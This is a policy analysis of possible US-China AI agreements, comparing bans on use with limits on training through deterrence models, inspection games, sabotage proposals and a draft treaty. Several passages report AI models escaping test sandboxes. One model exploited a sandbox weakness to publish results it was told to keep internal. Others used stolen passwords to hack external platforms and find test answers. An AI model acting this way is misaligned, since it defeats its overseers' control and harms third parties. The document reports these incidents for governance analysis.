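A hidden laboratory would struggle to add chips or staff, because large purchases and open recruitment attract attention. If progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, a government could hide a modest laboratory and still pull ahead. Otherwise, even a laboratory that started with the best model might fall behind rivals that operate openly with bigger budgets.

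Experiments would be harder to hide than the agents. Under the assumptions in the earlier inspection example, 30,000 agents would need about 1,500 chips, but researchers also need to test their ideas by training many experimental models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Agents can't fully replace this computing. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent. A state could get enough computing by hiding the work inside a large, lawful research programme, but more people might then learn about it.

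The advantage also depends on how much lawful models speed up rivals' research. Suppose a secret model doubles a hidden laboratory's pace of research, while lawful models let its rivals work one and a half times as fast as before. After a year, the laboratory has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and its rivals have made one and a half, so it has gained six months on them. If the secret model were no better than the lawful ones, the laboratory would gain no advantage.

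### Accidents that expose a secret model

Outsiders sometimes learn about an internal model because it does something its developer did not intend. OpenAI tested its long-running model on a benchmark for training a small language model. It told the model to post the results only to Slack, an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block its outside access, then posted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries.

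Such accidents are an unreliable way to detect secret models. A state that wanted to hide a model could keep it on machines with no outside connection. If the model escaped anyway, outsiders might see a clever piece of code or an unexplained intrusion without learning what had produced it. OpenAI published an account of its incident, but a government in breach of a treaty would have strong reason to deny one. Developers also learn from accidents. OpenAI paused access to its model, then restored it with a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can stop them. A long period without incidents could therefore mean either that a state has no secret model or that it controls one well.

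### What a clause on internal deployment would change

A ban on named attacks or connections reaches many battlefield systems and some cyberattacks, but it misses the search for software flaws, weapons design, AI research and most intelligence work. A capability ceiling or approval rule could reach all of these if it covered regular use inside the organisation that built the model. Drafters could make this explicit with a clause such as this one, invented for illustration:

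> No Party shall allow anyone, including a model's developer, to use a covered model regularly for AI research, weapons design, cyber operations, intelligence or military planning without the Joint Council's approval.

Restricting internal use would close most of the gap on paper, but it would also restrict the development that the agreement was supposed to leave free. A developer has to run a new model to test it, and may use it to write training material for the next one. Drafters could exempt tests of the model itself and limit the number of agents that do other work, but a developer might then label ordinary research as testing to avoid the limit.

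To check such a clause, inspectors would need a list of all covered models, including unreleased ones, and records of what each was doing. Epoch AI suggests that developers could sort their logs of internal AI use into categories such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". Inspectors would also need to compare the logs with the laboratory's computing use and interview its staff. METR had much of this access for 11 weeks, with the company's cooperation, and was still uncertain how large the speed-up was and what caused it.

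Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. An inspector would need roughly the same access, but few governments would grant it to a rival, whose experts could learn how to build the model. Neutral evaluators who reported only whether a laboratory complied would reduce this risk, if both sides trusted them.

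A lighter clause could require governments to report how much of their AI research is done by AI. OpenAI already wants the law to require laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Such reports would give early warning if research sped up in declared laboratories, but a government hiding a model would leave it out of its reports.

Undeclared laboratories are a problem for the stricter clause too, and the clause could increase their lead. If a hidden laboratory's rivals obeyed the clause and stopped using their best models for research, they might fall back to the old pace. The hidden laboratory would then gain a full year on them in its first year, instead of six months.

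## Can a ban on use deter secret training?

A ban on use can deter a state from secretly training a model only if the state wants the model mainly for something the agreement forbids. A state that wants to keep a model unused as insurance isn't planning a violation, so better detection of forbidden use or harsher penalties for it won't stop the state from training one.

### Two decisions

Suppose a government first decides whether to train a powerful model, and then whether to exploit it in a way the agreement forbids. Its choices depend on five quantities:

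- *V* is the gain from exploiting the model successfully.
- *P* is the penalty if the other parties catch the government in time.
- *x* is the chance that they detect the exploitation and respond before the gain is secure.
- *C* is the cost of training.
- *H* is the hedge value, or what the government gains from holding an unused model as insurance against cheating by others.

If the others respond in time, the government gains nothing and pays the penalty. Its expected gain from exploitation is therefore:

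(1 − *x*)*V* − *xP*

This falls to zero when *x* = *V* ÷ (*V* + *P*). The numbers that follow are invented, and only their proportions matter.

With *V* = 100 and *P* = 150, exploitation stops being worthwhile at *x* = 100 ÷ 250 = 0.40. If the gain is ten times larger and the penalty stays the same, that threshold rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,150, or about 0.87.

Better detection can't always raise *x* to that level. Suppose the others can respond to only 80 per cent of the violations they detect before the gain is secure. Even if they detect every violation, *x* cannot exceed 0.80. That is enough to deter the government in the first case, but in the second it still expects to gain 0.20 × 1,000 − 0.80 × 150 = 80. To deter it, the others would have to respond faster or raise the penalty above 250.

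If training is legal, the government trains when the larger of *H* and the expected gain from exploitation exceeds *C*. With *C* = 10 and *H* = 20, it trains whatever *x* is, because the hedge is worth twice its cost. Even if detection were certain, the government would still build the model, though it wouldn't exploit it. If the hedge were worth nothing to the same government and *V* were 100, it would train only if *x* were below 0.36. So a ban on use can deter training in principle, but only where the hedge value is low.

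Now suppose the agreement also forbids training, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching a secret training run, with a penalty of 150. The expected cost of training rises to:

10 + 0.10 × 150 = 25

In this example, a ban on training deters the government that would train only as a hedge, while a ban on use does not. Any chance of detection above about 7 per cent would be enough to deter it, so fairly weak inspections could work. But they would not stop the government that expects to gain 80 from exploitation, which trains under either ban.

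### How legal stockpiles raise hedge value

The government can estimate hedge value by multiplying the chance it sees of a rival breaking the agreement by the loss that having a model ready would prevent. A 10 per cent chance and a preventable loss of 200 give the hedge value of 20 used above.

If the rival then builds a stock of powerful unused models, which a ban on use allows, it could break the agreement within hours. The government might put the chance of this at 30 per cent, which raises *H* to 60. The government then enlarges its own stock, the rival does the same for the same reason, and both keep building even though neither intends to cheat. Before the Second World War, armies kept stockpiles of gas as insurance against a similar breach, and Germany's grew to include nerve agents.

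An unused AI model also loses its value as insurance sooner than a gas shell does. If the rival trains a better model a year later, the older one may not be able to counter it, so the government has to keep training new models to stay insured.

If the hedge value is 60, the ban on training in the example also fails, because the expected cost is only 25. Inspectors would need a one-in-three chance of catching a secret run, instead of one in fifteen. A limit on training is therefore easier to enforce before large stockpiles exist.

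An agreement that restricts use but leaves training legal removes one reason for a government to hide a model it trained as a hedge. A government that wants to discourage a rival from cheating also has good reason to show that it holds a comparable model. But it might still keep the model secret because it fears theft or sabotage, or because it plans to surprise the rival. If it discloses nothing, the rival can't tell which of these reasons applies.

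### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that one decision-maker knows all five quantities and cares only about the average outcome. Real leaders know none of them well, and many are cautious. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, points out that a high chance of failure might deter risk-averse leaders even when the gamble is favourable on average. Fear or ambition could also push leaders to gamble when the odds are poor.

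Exploitation also takes many forms, some harder to detect than others. Suppose a government would gain only 30 from secretly using the model to sort intercepted messages, and its rivals have a 5 per cent chance of catching it. Its expected gain is 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 150 = 21, more than twice the cost of training. It may therefore train the model for this purpose even if the penalties deter every conspicuous use.

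The cost of training may matter less than the example suggests, because companies already train general-purpose models for profit, and a government that adapts one pays only for the adaptation. However, the deterrence model leaves out the risk that a secret system escapes its owner's control, which would make exploiting the system less attractive to a government that took this risk seriously.

The calculation also treats *H* as a separate benefit. In practice, a government can train a model now and decide later whether to exploit it, so the option to cheat may make the insurance more valuable.

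### What inspection games add

Inspectors choose how often to look, and a cheat tries to guess when they will. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s under the name "inspection game". Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, analysed an inspector who has fewer visits than the other side has chances to cheat. The inspector has to be unpredictable, because a violator who knew the schedule would wait to cheat until no visit was due.

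Negotiators faced a version of this problem in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. If they recorded, say, 50 suspicious tremors a year, three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of catching one secret test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. To deter that test, the penalty would have to be about 16 times the gain from cheating if there were three inspections, and about six times if there were seven. Daley notes that both governments' numbers were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty, not technical findings. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

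Surprisingly, the theory also implies that a larger penalty can reduce inspections without reducing cheating. Suppose the inspector loses 2 each time it inspects and 100 from each undetected violation, and every inspection exposes and stops any violation under way. If neither side can predict the other, they settle into a pattern in which neither gains by changing its behaviour. With *V* = 100 and *P* = 150, the inspector looks 40 per cent of the time and the other side cheats 2 per cent of the time. At that rate of cheating, the inspector's expected loss is 2 whether or not it inspects. If the penalty doubles to 300, less checking is needed to remove the expected gain from cheating, so the inspector looks only 25 per cent of the time, but the other side still cheats 2 per cent of the time.

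A harsher penalty therefore reduces cheating only if inspectors keep looking as often as before. Otherwise, it just saves them effort. A treaty can commit them to a fixed rate. If they must look at least 41 per cent of the time, cheating is never worthwhile at the original penalty. This favours permanent monitoring of AI over inspections that governments request only when they are suspicious.

### Hidden programmes and preventive war

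A rival that can't rely on inspection may consider attacking first. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power, and a rival that can start a preventive war to stop the shift. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of war deters any large and rapid shift, so the state doesn't invest and the rival doesn't attack.

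The outcome changes when the state can hide its investment. It may be tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them only once they are finished. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. For example, American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out to be mostly defunct.

Their condition for when an investment isn't worth making resembles the comparison with *C* above. In the 2016 version of their online appendix, Debs and Monteiro write it as:

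δ[*w*(1) − *w*(0)] ≤ *k*

Here *w*(1) and *w*(0) are the state's prospects in a war with and without the new weapons, δ discounts them because they lie in the future, and *k* is the cost of the investment. The model has no separate decision about whether to use the weapons, because they shift power as soon as they exist.

An agreement that restricts deployment but not training tries to make deployment a separate decision that rivals can deter. If moving from a trained model to a forbidden deployment took months and rivals could watch, secret training would be much less dangerous, because they could still threaten to respond before the model was deployed. That may hold for battlefield systems but probably not for cyberattacks, where a country could go from legally holding models to having carried out an attack within hours.

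Attacking states on suspicion alone would also weaken deterrence, because complying with the agreement would protect a state less. Suppose a compliant state still has a 10 per cent chance of being penalised by mistake. With *V* = 100 and *P* = 150, the probability of punishment needed to deter exploitation rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Inspections that clear innocent states are therefore nearly as useful as those that catch guilty ones.

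### Where the penalty could come from

Economic sanctions are the most familiar penalty, and governments can adjust them to the seriousness of the breach. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access, with enhanced inspections for milder breaches, and wants the parties to agree in advance on the penalty for each breach. But sanctions usually take months or years to hurt. If they come too late to take away the gain, a government with *V* = 100 and *P* = 150 will exploit its model unless the chance of detection exceeds 0.67. With *V* = 1,000 and the same *P*, it will exploit the model even if detection is certain.

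The United States also has less leverage over China than it seems, because it already restricts exports of advanced chips. To withhold chips as a penalty, it would first have to relax some restrictions in return for compliance. Officials who see the restrictions as part of a technological contest would resist that.

If the other parties respond to a violation by withdrawing from the treaty, the violator loses whatever it gained from their restraint. That loss may be large for a state that is behind, because the leader would resume using its best models. The threat of withdrawal is weak against a state that expects its secret model to put it permanently ahead.

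Matching deployment works mainly by reducing *V*. Suppose a secret model would be worth 1,000 to a state that was alone in using it for a year, but only 100 if a rival deployed a comparable model within weeks. The probability of a timely response needed to deter exploitation would then fall from 0.87 to 0.40. The threat to match is also credible, because a rival with a model ready would want to deploy it anyway. Allowing states to stockpile trained models therefore makes forbidden use less attractive, but it also gives them more reason to keep training.

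### The threat of sabotage

The most debated proposal would use sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The paper is especially concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities.

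Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will have a motive for sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because a government that expects a rival to become overwhelmingly powerful won't trust promises of peaceful use. They want to make the danger of sabotage more predictable through agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and, later, inspections. Their chief red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research with full autonomy. This is a form of internal deployment, so the threat of sabotage could in principle enforce a limit on use without restricting ordinary training.

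However, sabotage may not be much of a penalty. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged. In the model, sabotage that only destroys the programme leaves *P* at zero, so the state trains whenever (1 − *x*)*V* exceeds *C*, even without any hedge value. With *C* = 10, deterring training would require *x*, the chance of stopping the programme, to reach 0.90 when *V* is 100 and 0.99 when *V* is 1,000.

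Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the rival keeps racing. The rival must spend heavily to protect its data centres, which leaves less for research. It may avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it rejects talks and hardens its facilities, it also reveals its intentions. These are good reasons to expect a slower race, which Hendrycks and Khoja count as a success. But delay answers the objection only if governments use the extra time to reach an agreement they can enforce.

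MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay AI projects. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, and admits are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress but not halt it permanently.

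Rivals might try to make the consequences of failure severe enough by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI calls this a change from deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm even if the act succeeds. Punishment would raise *P*, but it would also make war much more likely.

### Can states agree where sabotage begins?

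Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the threat of sabotage lacks one. Companies' own measurements suggest that the automation of AI research is gradual, and a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a system that has crossed the threshold may be very close to a decisive weapon, so the rival would have little time to respond.

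Hendrycks and Khoja say a huge fleet of fully autonomous AI systems designing their successors would be clear enough. They also think imprecise threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a blackout would be obvious, while a laboratory could move from supervised to fully automated research without any outward change.

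Even a clear red line is useless if nobody can tell who has crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and suspect a race to superintelligence, when China is preparing a national cloud service. Analysts who count chips could also miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors' models.

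Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself, not the sabotage proposal. They expect the threat of sabotage to give governments a reason to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't use that threat to get inspections if it needs the inspections to see the activity it is threatening to punish. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but that looks like blackmail, and inspections obtained this way would be hard to trust.

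The proposal also depends on AI projects remaining open to attack. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that the proposal is stable only while rivals can see each other's projects well and sabotage them easily. Projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but not enough to keep foreign governments out. A state that took the threat seriously would have a reason to improve its security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left.

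The threat of sabotage would protect limits on training or mass automated research better than a ban on particular uses that leaves training legal. Sabotage works best against a large data centre in the middle of a long project. Once training is complete, a strike on one building won't destroy a model whose weights are also stored elsewhere. Attackers could still destroy the chips needed to run the model at scale, but a small deployment for espionage might survive.

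Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimated how likely the proposal's logic is to work against the United States. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gave a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down:

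0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25 per cent

These are one researcher's judgements, and he treats the steps as largely independent. Still, a one-in-four chance is too low for an agreement to rely on, but high enough that both governments should plan for attempted sabotage.

### Would a lead be decisive?

The calculation depends on *V*, and experts disagree widely about how large *V* is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and that it would keep its lead by developing each later weapon faster than its rivals could. If they are right, *V* may be too large for any ordinary penalty to match.

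Delaney gives reasons for doubt. States can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, where a cyberattack can't reach them. An attempt to disable every weapon by other means would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. A lagging state might also steal the leader's model or follow closely enough that no large gap ever opens. Even with the same model, though, a country with too few chips might be unable to compete.

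Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state would almost certainly win, from an overwhelming one, with which it would win with negligible losses. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose several cities in a war or give up valuable trade, which would reduce *V*.

Economists have a similar dispute about whether an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work, would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) contrasts two views. In one, rivals invest, imitate and move resources, so the lead erodes. In the other, the leader uses AGI to entrench its position and permanently limit a rival's ability to compete. A leader whose advantage would erode within a year has much less reason to risk a penalty for secret training.

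The speed of progress affects the time to respond as well as the size of the prize. Suppose rivals detect 90 per cent of violations and can answer 80 per cent of those in time, so *x* = 0.72. If *V* is 100, exploitation doesn't pay. Now suppose AI research accelerates until rivals can answer only half of the violations they detect, and the prize grows to 1,000. Then *x* falls to 0.45 and the expected gain is:

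0.55 × 1,000 − 0.45 × 150 = 482.5

MIRI thinks fully automated research could plausibly move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Delaney thinks that timeline is the most likely to provoke a response, because a slower process might never give the leader a decisive advantage and a faster one might take rivals by surprise. The available evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is consistent with a growing lead but doesn't suggest a jump within days.

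Governments will act on the advantage they believe AGI would bring. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. An exaggerated belief in decisive advantage could thus be dangerous even if the advantage never appears. It could also prevent an agreement from starting because, as Daley observes, a leader who expects a lasting monopoly has no incentive to accept monitoring.

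Some analysts would rather reduce the advantage a country would gain by developing advanced AI first than increase the penalty for trying. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. They don't propose to restrict AI progress or to win the race. Another paper from RAND argues that, in plausible intermediate scenarios, countries that lose the race could pull ahead later through modest advantages in resilience and risk management.

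If better defences halved *V* from 1,000 to 500, exploitation would stop being worthwhile at *x* = 0.77, within the 0.80 limit that made the original case impossible to deter. Better defences could also weaken the motive to hedge. If a rival's violation would do half as much damage, a ready model would prevent a loss of 100 instead of 200. At the original 10 per cent chance of cheating, the hedge value would fall to 10, no more than the cost of training. Nobody has shown that defences can achieve this against the most capable models, and a state that secretly improved its defences might look as if it were preparing to attack.

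## How do limits on use compare with limits on training, and can they be combined?

Limits on use and limits on training protect against different accidents. A limit on training is little help if an army connects a faulty model to its missiles, because the model may already be widely available. If a new model escapes from a laboratory during a test, a ban on military use doesn't apply, because nobody has put the model into service. A government that fears both accidents will want parts of both kinds of agreement.

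### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has written a full treaty to limit training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which it published in November 2025 and has since revised. The aim is to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work.

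The rules depend on how much computation a training run uses:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Models that predate the treaty may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

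The upper limit is a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model the authors considered near the state of the art in August 2025. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Experts also disagree about where to set the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares earlier proposals and finds that their thresholds for regulating training run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

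To enforce the limits, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (together worth about $500,000) into declared sites that inspectors can monitor, within 120 days. The technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the smaller clusters would be of little use for a forbidden training run unless somebody secretly combined many of them.

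Better algorithms would gradually undermine these controls. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need far fewer after four years:

10,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 123 chips

According to the draft, a site with 10,000 chips is relatively easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading training across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. The draft acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but says inspectors could enforce these restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The research restrictions still seem the easiest part of the treaty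 to break unnoticed, because a new idea doesn't require a building or a power supply.

### The charge that states would cheat

Critics object that governments would sign such a treaty and train models in secret. The draft would counter this by using many detection methods at once, so a government that cheated would have to hide its chips, staff, purchases and electricity use. The United States and China would also keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the technical body.

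Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, members could request inspections at short notice, and a state would have five days to answer an inquiry. If the Council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could carry out cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence.

These powers would be more useful against other countries than against the two leading ones, the United States and China. Because the Council needs consensus, either could apparently block a finding against itself. The other would then have to respond alone, with all the problems of deterrence by sabotage. The paper concedes that a government could undermine the search for chips on its own territory, and that it is hard to predict how well the proposed measures would work.

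They are even less sure about monitoring inference. One of their ideas is to connect chips with slow cables. Training needs much faster connections than inference does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so the chips could answer requests but could not train a large model. This doesn't separate harmless inference from dangerous inference, such as research that helps to create superintelligence. They call the difficulty of monitoring for dangerous inference "unclear" and warn that the task will get harder as models improve and might become impossible.

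In August 2025, the paper could largely set aside the problem of models advancing AI research, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do so. That is much harder to assume now that METR estimates Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace of improvement, mostly by using its own AI. The paper also says that governments must control inference as well as training if a model can substantially automate AI development. By that reasoning, a treaty adopted now would probably have to limit companies' internal use of their models too.

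### Declaring training runs without capping them

Daley examines a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it. The agreement would not limit the size of declared runs. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not alter without leaving a trace. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

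Each country would lose the chance to surprise the other but gain some protection from being surprised, provided the warning arrives in time. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days. If the rival discovers it on day 30, it has two months to demand an inspection, threaten a response or speed up its own work. If it discovers the run on day 100, the developer has a finished model and may already have copied the weights to several sites. This is why Daley wants evidence from the chips during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

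Scholefield and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which national AI safety institutes would audit the models, information security and management of large projects, and could pause any project that posed an unacceptable risk. Unlike a declaration, this would let outsiders stop a dangerous project. But the UK's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, so auditors would often have to decide on weak evidence whether to halt a rival's most valuable project.

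### How much verification is enough?

Any limit on training raises the question of how much undetected cheating is acceptable. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that science alone cannot settle this. Experts can measure how often an instrument misses a violation or gives a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

His example comes from the debate over a complete ban on nuclear tests. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity, but how useful this was depended on the rock, the construction work and the other traces a test would leave, all of which were uncertain. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating made the ban unacceptable. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of the operation and the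 consequences of being caught.

A similar argument over AI might start with the possibility of splitting one training run among many companies. Negotiators would have to decide what size of hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents could treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement was unverifiable. Meeting their demands would require giving inspectors more access, which would increase the inspected state's fear of espionage. If that state then restricted access to its data, more doubt would remain and the demands would grow again.

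Daley wants the two countries to test verification methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed, using agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles and that unofficial exercises could start them.

The right standard for detection also depends on the danger. MIRI insists that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once, so its proposal needs nearly perfect detection. A government that only wants warning of its rival's largest projects can tolerate missing small ones. The standard can be lower still for a rule against accidental war, because most armed forces want to control their own weapons anyway, and the rule makes accidents less likely wherever forces follow it.

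### Which dangers does each regime cover?

The table compares a ban on use alone, Daley's reference case and MIRI's draft treaty. It assumes that the parties broadly comply.

| Danger | Ban on use | Declared training without a cap | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental war | Direct protection | Very little | Very little, since armies can still connect existing models |
| Deliberate military surprise | Forbids some attacks but gives little warning | Warning of powerful new models, but not of new uses for old ones | Far fewer powerful new models; existing ones remain available |
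| Misuse by others after theft or release | Very little, since thieves ignore it | Very little, unless developers must also protect their weights | Prevents the most dangerous new models but can't recall published ones |
| Loss of control during training or internal testing | None before deployment | Some warning, but no power to stop the work | Strong protection, if the limit is low enough |

A ban on use could make theft more damaging. If governments keep stocks of powerful models that they have promised not to use, criminal groups have more models to steal and are not bound by that promise. MIRI's proposed limit on training would stop those stocks from growing. However, MIRI accepts that nobody can prevent people from using the many models whose weights are already public.

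Developers have already lost control of AI models during testing. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment. They used previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords to hack into Hugging Face, a large AI platform, to find the answers to a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that three of its models had, between them, also broken into the systems of three other organisations.

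A ban on military use would not have covered these incidents. If the training runs had been declared, other governments would have known that the models existed, but not that the test environments were weak. MIRI's limit would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, because models this capable must have taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would also have prevented every beneficial use of the same models. A narrower rule on how developers isolate a model during tests might have been enough to prevent these incidents, though perhaps not enough to contain a much more capable model.

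### What a combined agreement could include

An agreement could leave training legal but attach duties to it. It would have six parts: a ban on certain uses, an incident channel, declaration of large training runs, limited inspection, rules for internal deployment, and agreed responses to violations.

The ban on use and the incident channel could come first, because they need no inspectors. The United States and China could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, define what a human must decide, and include attacks on nuclear command networks in the ban. They have already agreed to create a channel, but still need to staff it and settle which incidents to report. Together these measures would reduce the danger of accidental war. They also fit the governments' stated aims. Bessent described the new dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Business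 Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

Next, states would have to declare large training runs. A spy who discovered a covert model would then have proof of a violation before any attack took place.

A duty to declare also restricts governments less than a cap does. A government that wants a model as insurance can train one openly and give up only secrecy, so even a small chance of detection may persuade it to declare. The rule would do less to deter a government that needs secrecy for a surprise attack.

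The number of declarations would be manageable. MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. But the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an undeclared run just below 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now could produce a model that would take nearly 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today.

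MIRI's hypothetical sequence has a similar second stage. The two countries would notify each other of major training runs and deployments. They would also exchange confidential reports each year on the purpose, abilities and hardware of their most consequential systems, without revealing weights or algorithms.

Limited inspection could begin once joint trials have shown what the methods can detect and what they reveal. Inspectors might start with large commercial data centres and leave military sites until later. This would give the parties some confidence in each other's declarations.

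Rules for internal deployment would cover the period after a declared training run ends. Some could start when declarations do. Developers would have to isolate new models during tests, protect the weights from theft, and report serious escapes through the incident channel. These duties address the two dangers that a ban on use barely affects, and most developers have their own reasons to accept them. The stricter clause, which requires approval for regular internal use, would probably come last, because inspectors would need to see much of a laboratory's daily work.

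The parties should agree on responses to violations before inspections begin, because a government already under suspicion will contest any penalty. These could include the extra inspections and lost market access that Daley suggests, and permission for other parties to match a forbidden deployment. Deadlines should be shorter when the danger is greater. Five days to answer an inquiry, as in MIRI's draft, may be reasonable for a missing shipment of chips but far too long during a cyberattack.

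The agreement also needs a strict withdrawal clause. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, twice what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required, and a departing state must cooperate with measures to ensure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. A state might leave a combined agreement with finished models, so the clause should keep restricting their deployment during the notice period.

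The combined agreement would not cap training, but the parties could decide in advance what would make them negotiate a cap, such as a serious escape or a test result that both sides accept as alarming. Choosing the test would be hard. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the view that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help an amateur build a biological weapon. One suggestion is to work backwards from evidence that would unambiguously persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build such a weapon with AI help.

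This sequence starts with what governments will accept most easily, but leaves until last what advocates of a halt consider most urgent. Meanwhile, developers would keep training more powerful models, and governments could stockpile them.

### Would limits on use legitimise dangerous training?

Advocates of a halt fear that an agreement on use would give dangerous training official approval. Leaders could tell voters that AI was under control, and companies could invest on the assumption that larger models would stay legal. By the time governments wanted a cap, somebody might already have trained a system that nobody could control. MIRI argues that the world must stop before that happens, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which training run will produce such a system. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes US congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants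 Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and who wrote that "it can't wait until 2027."

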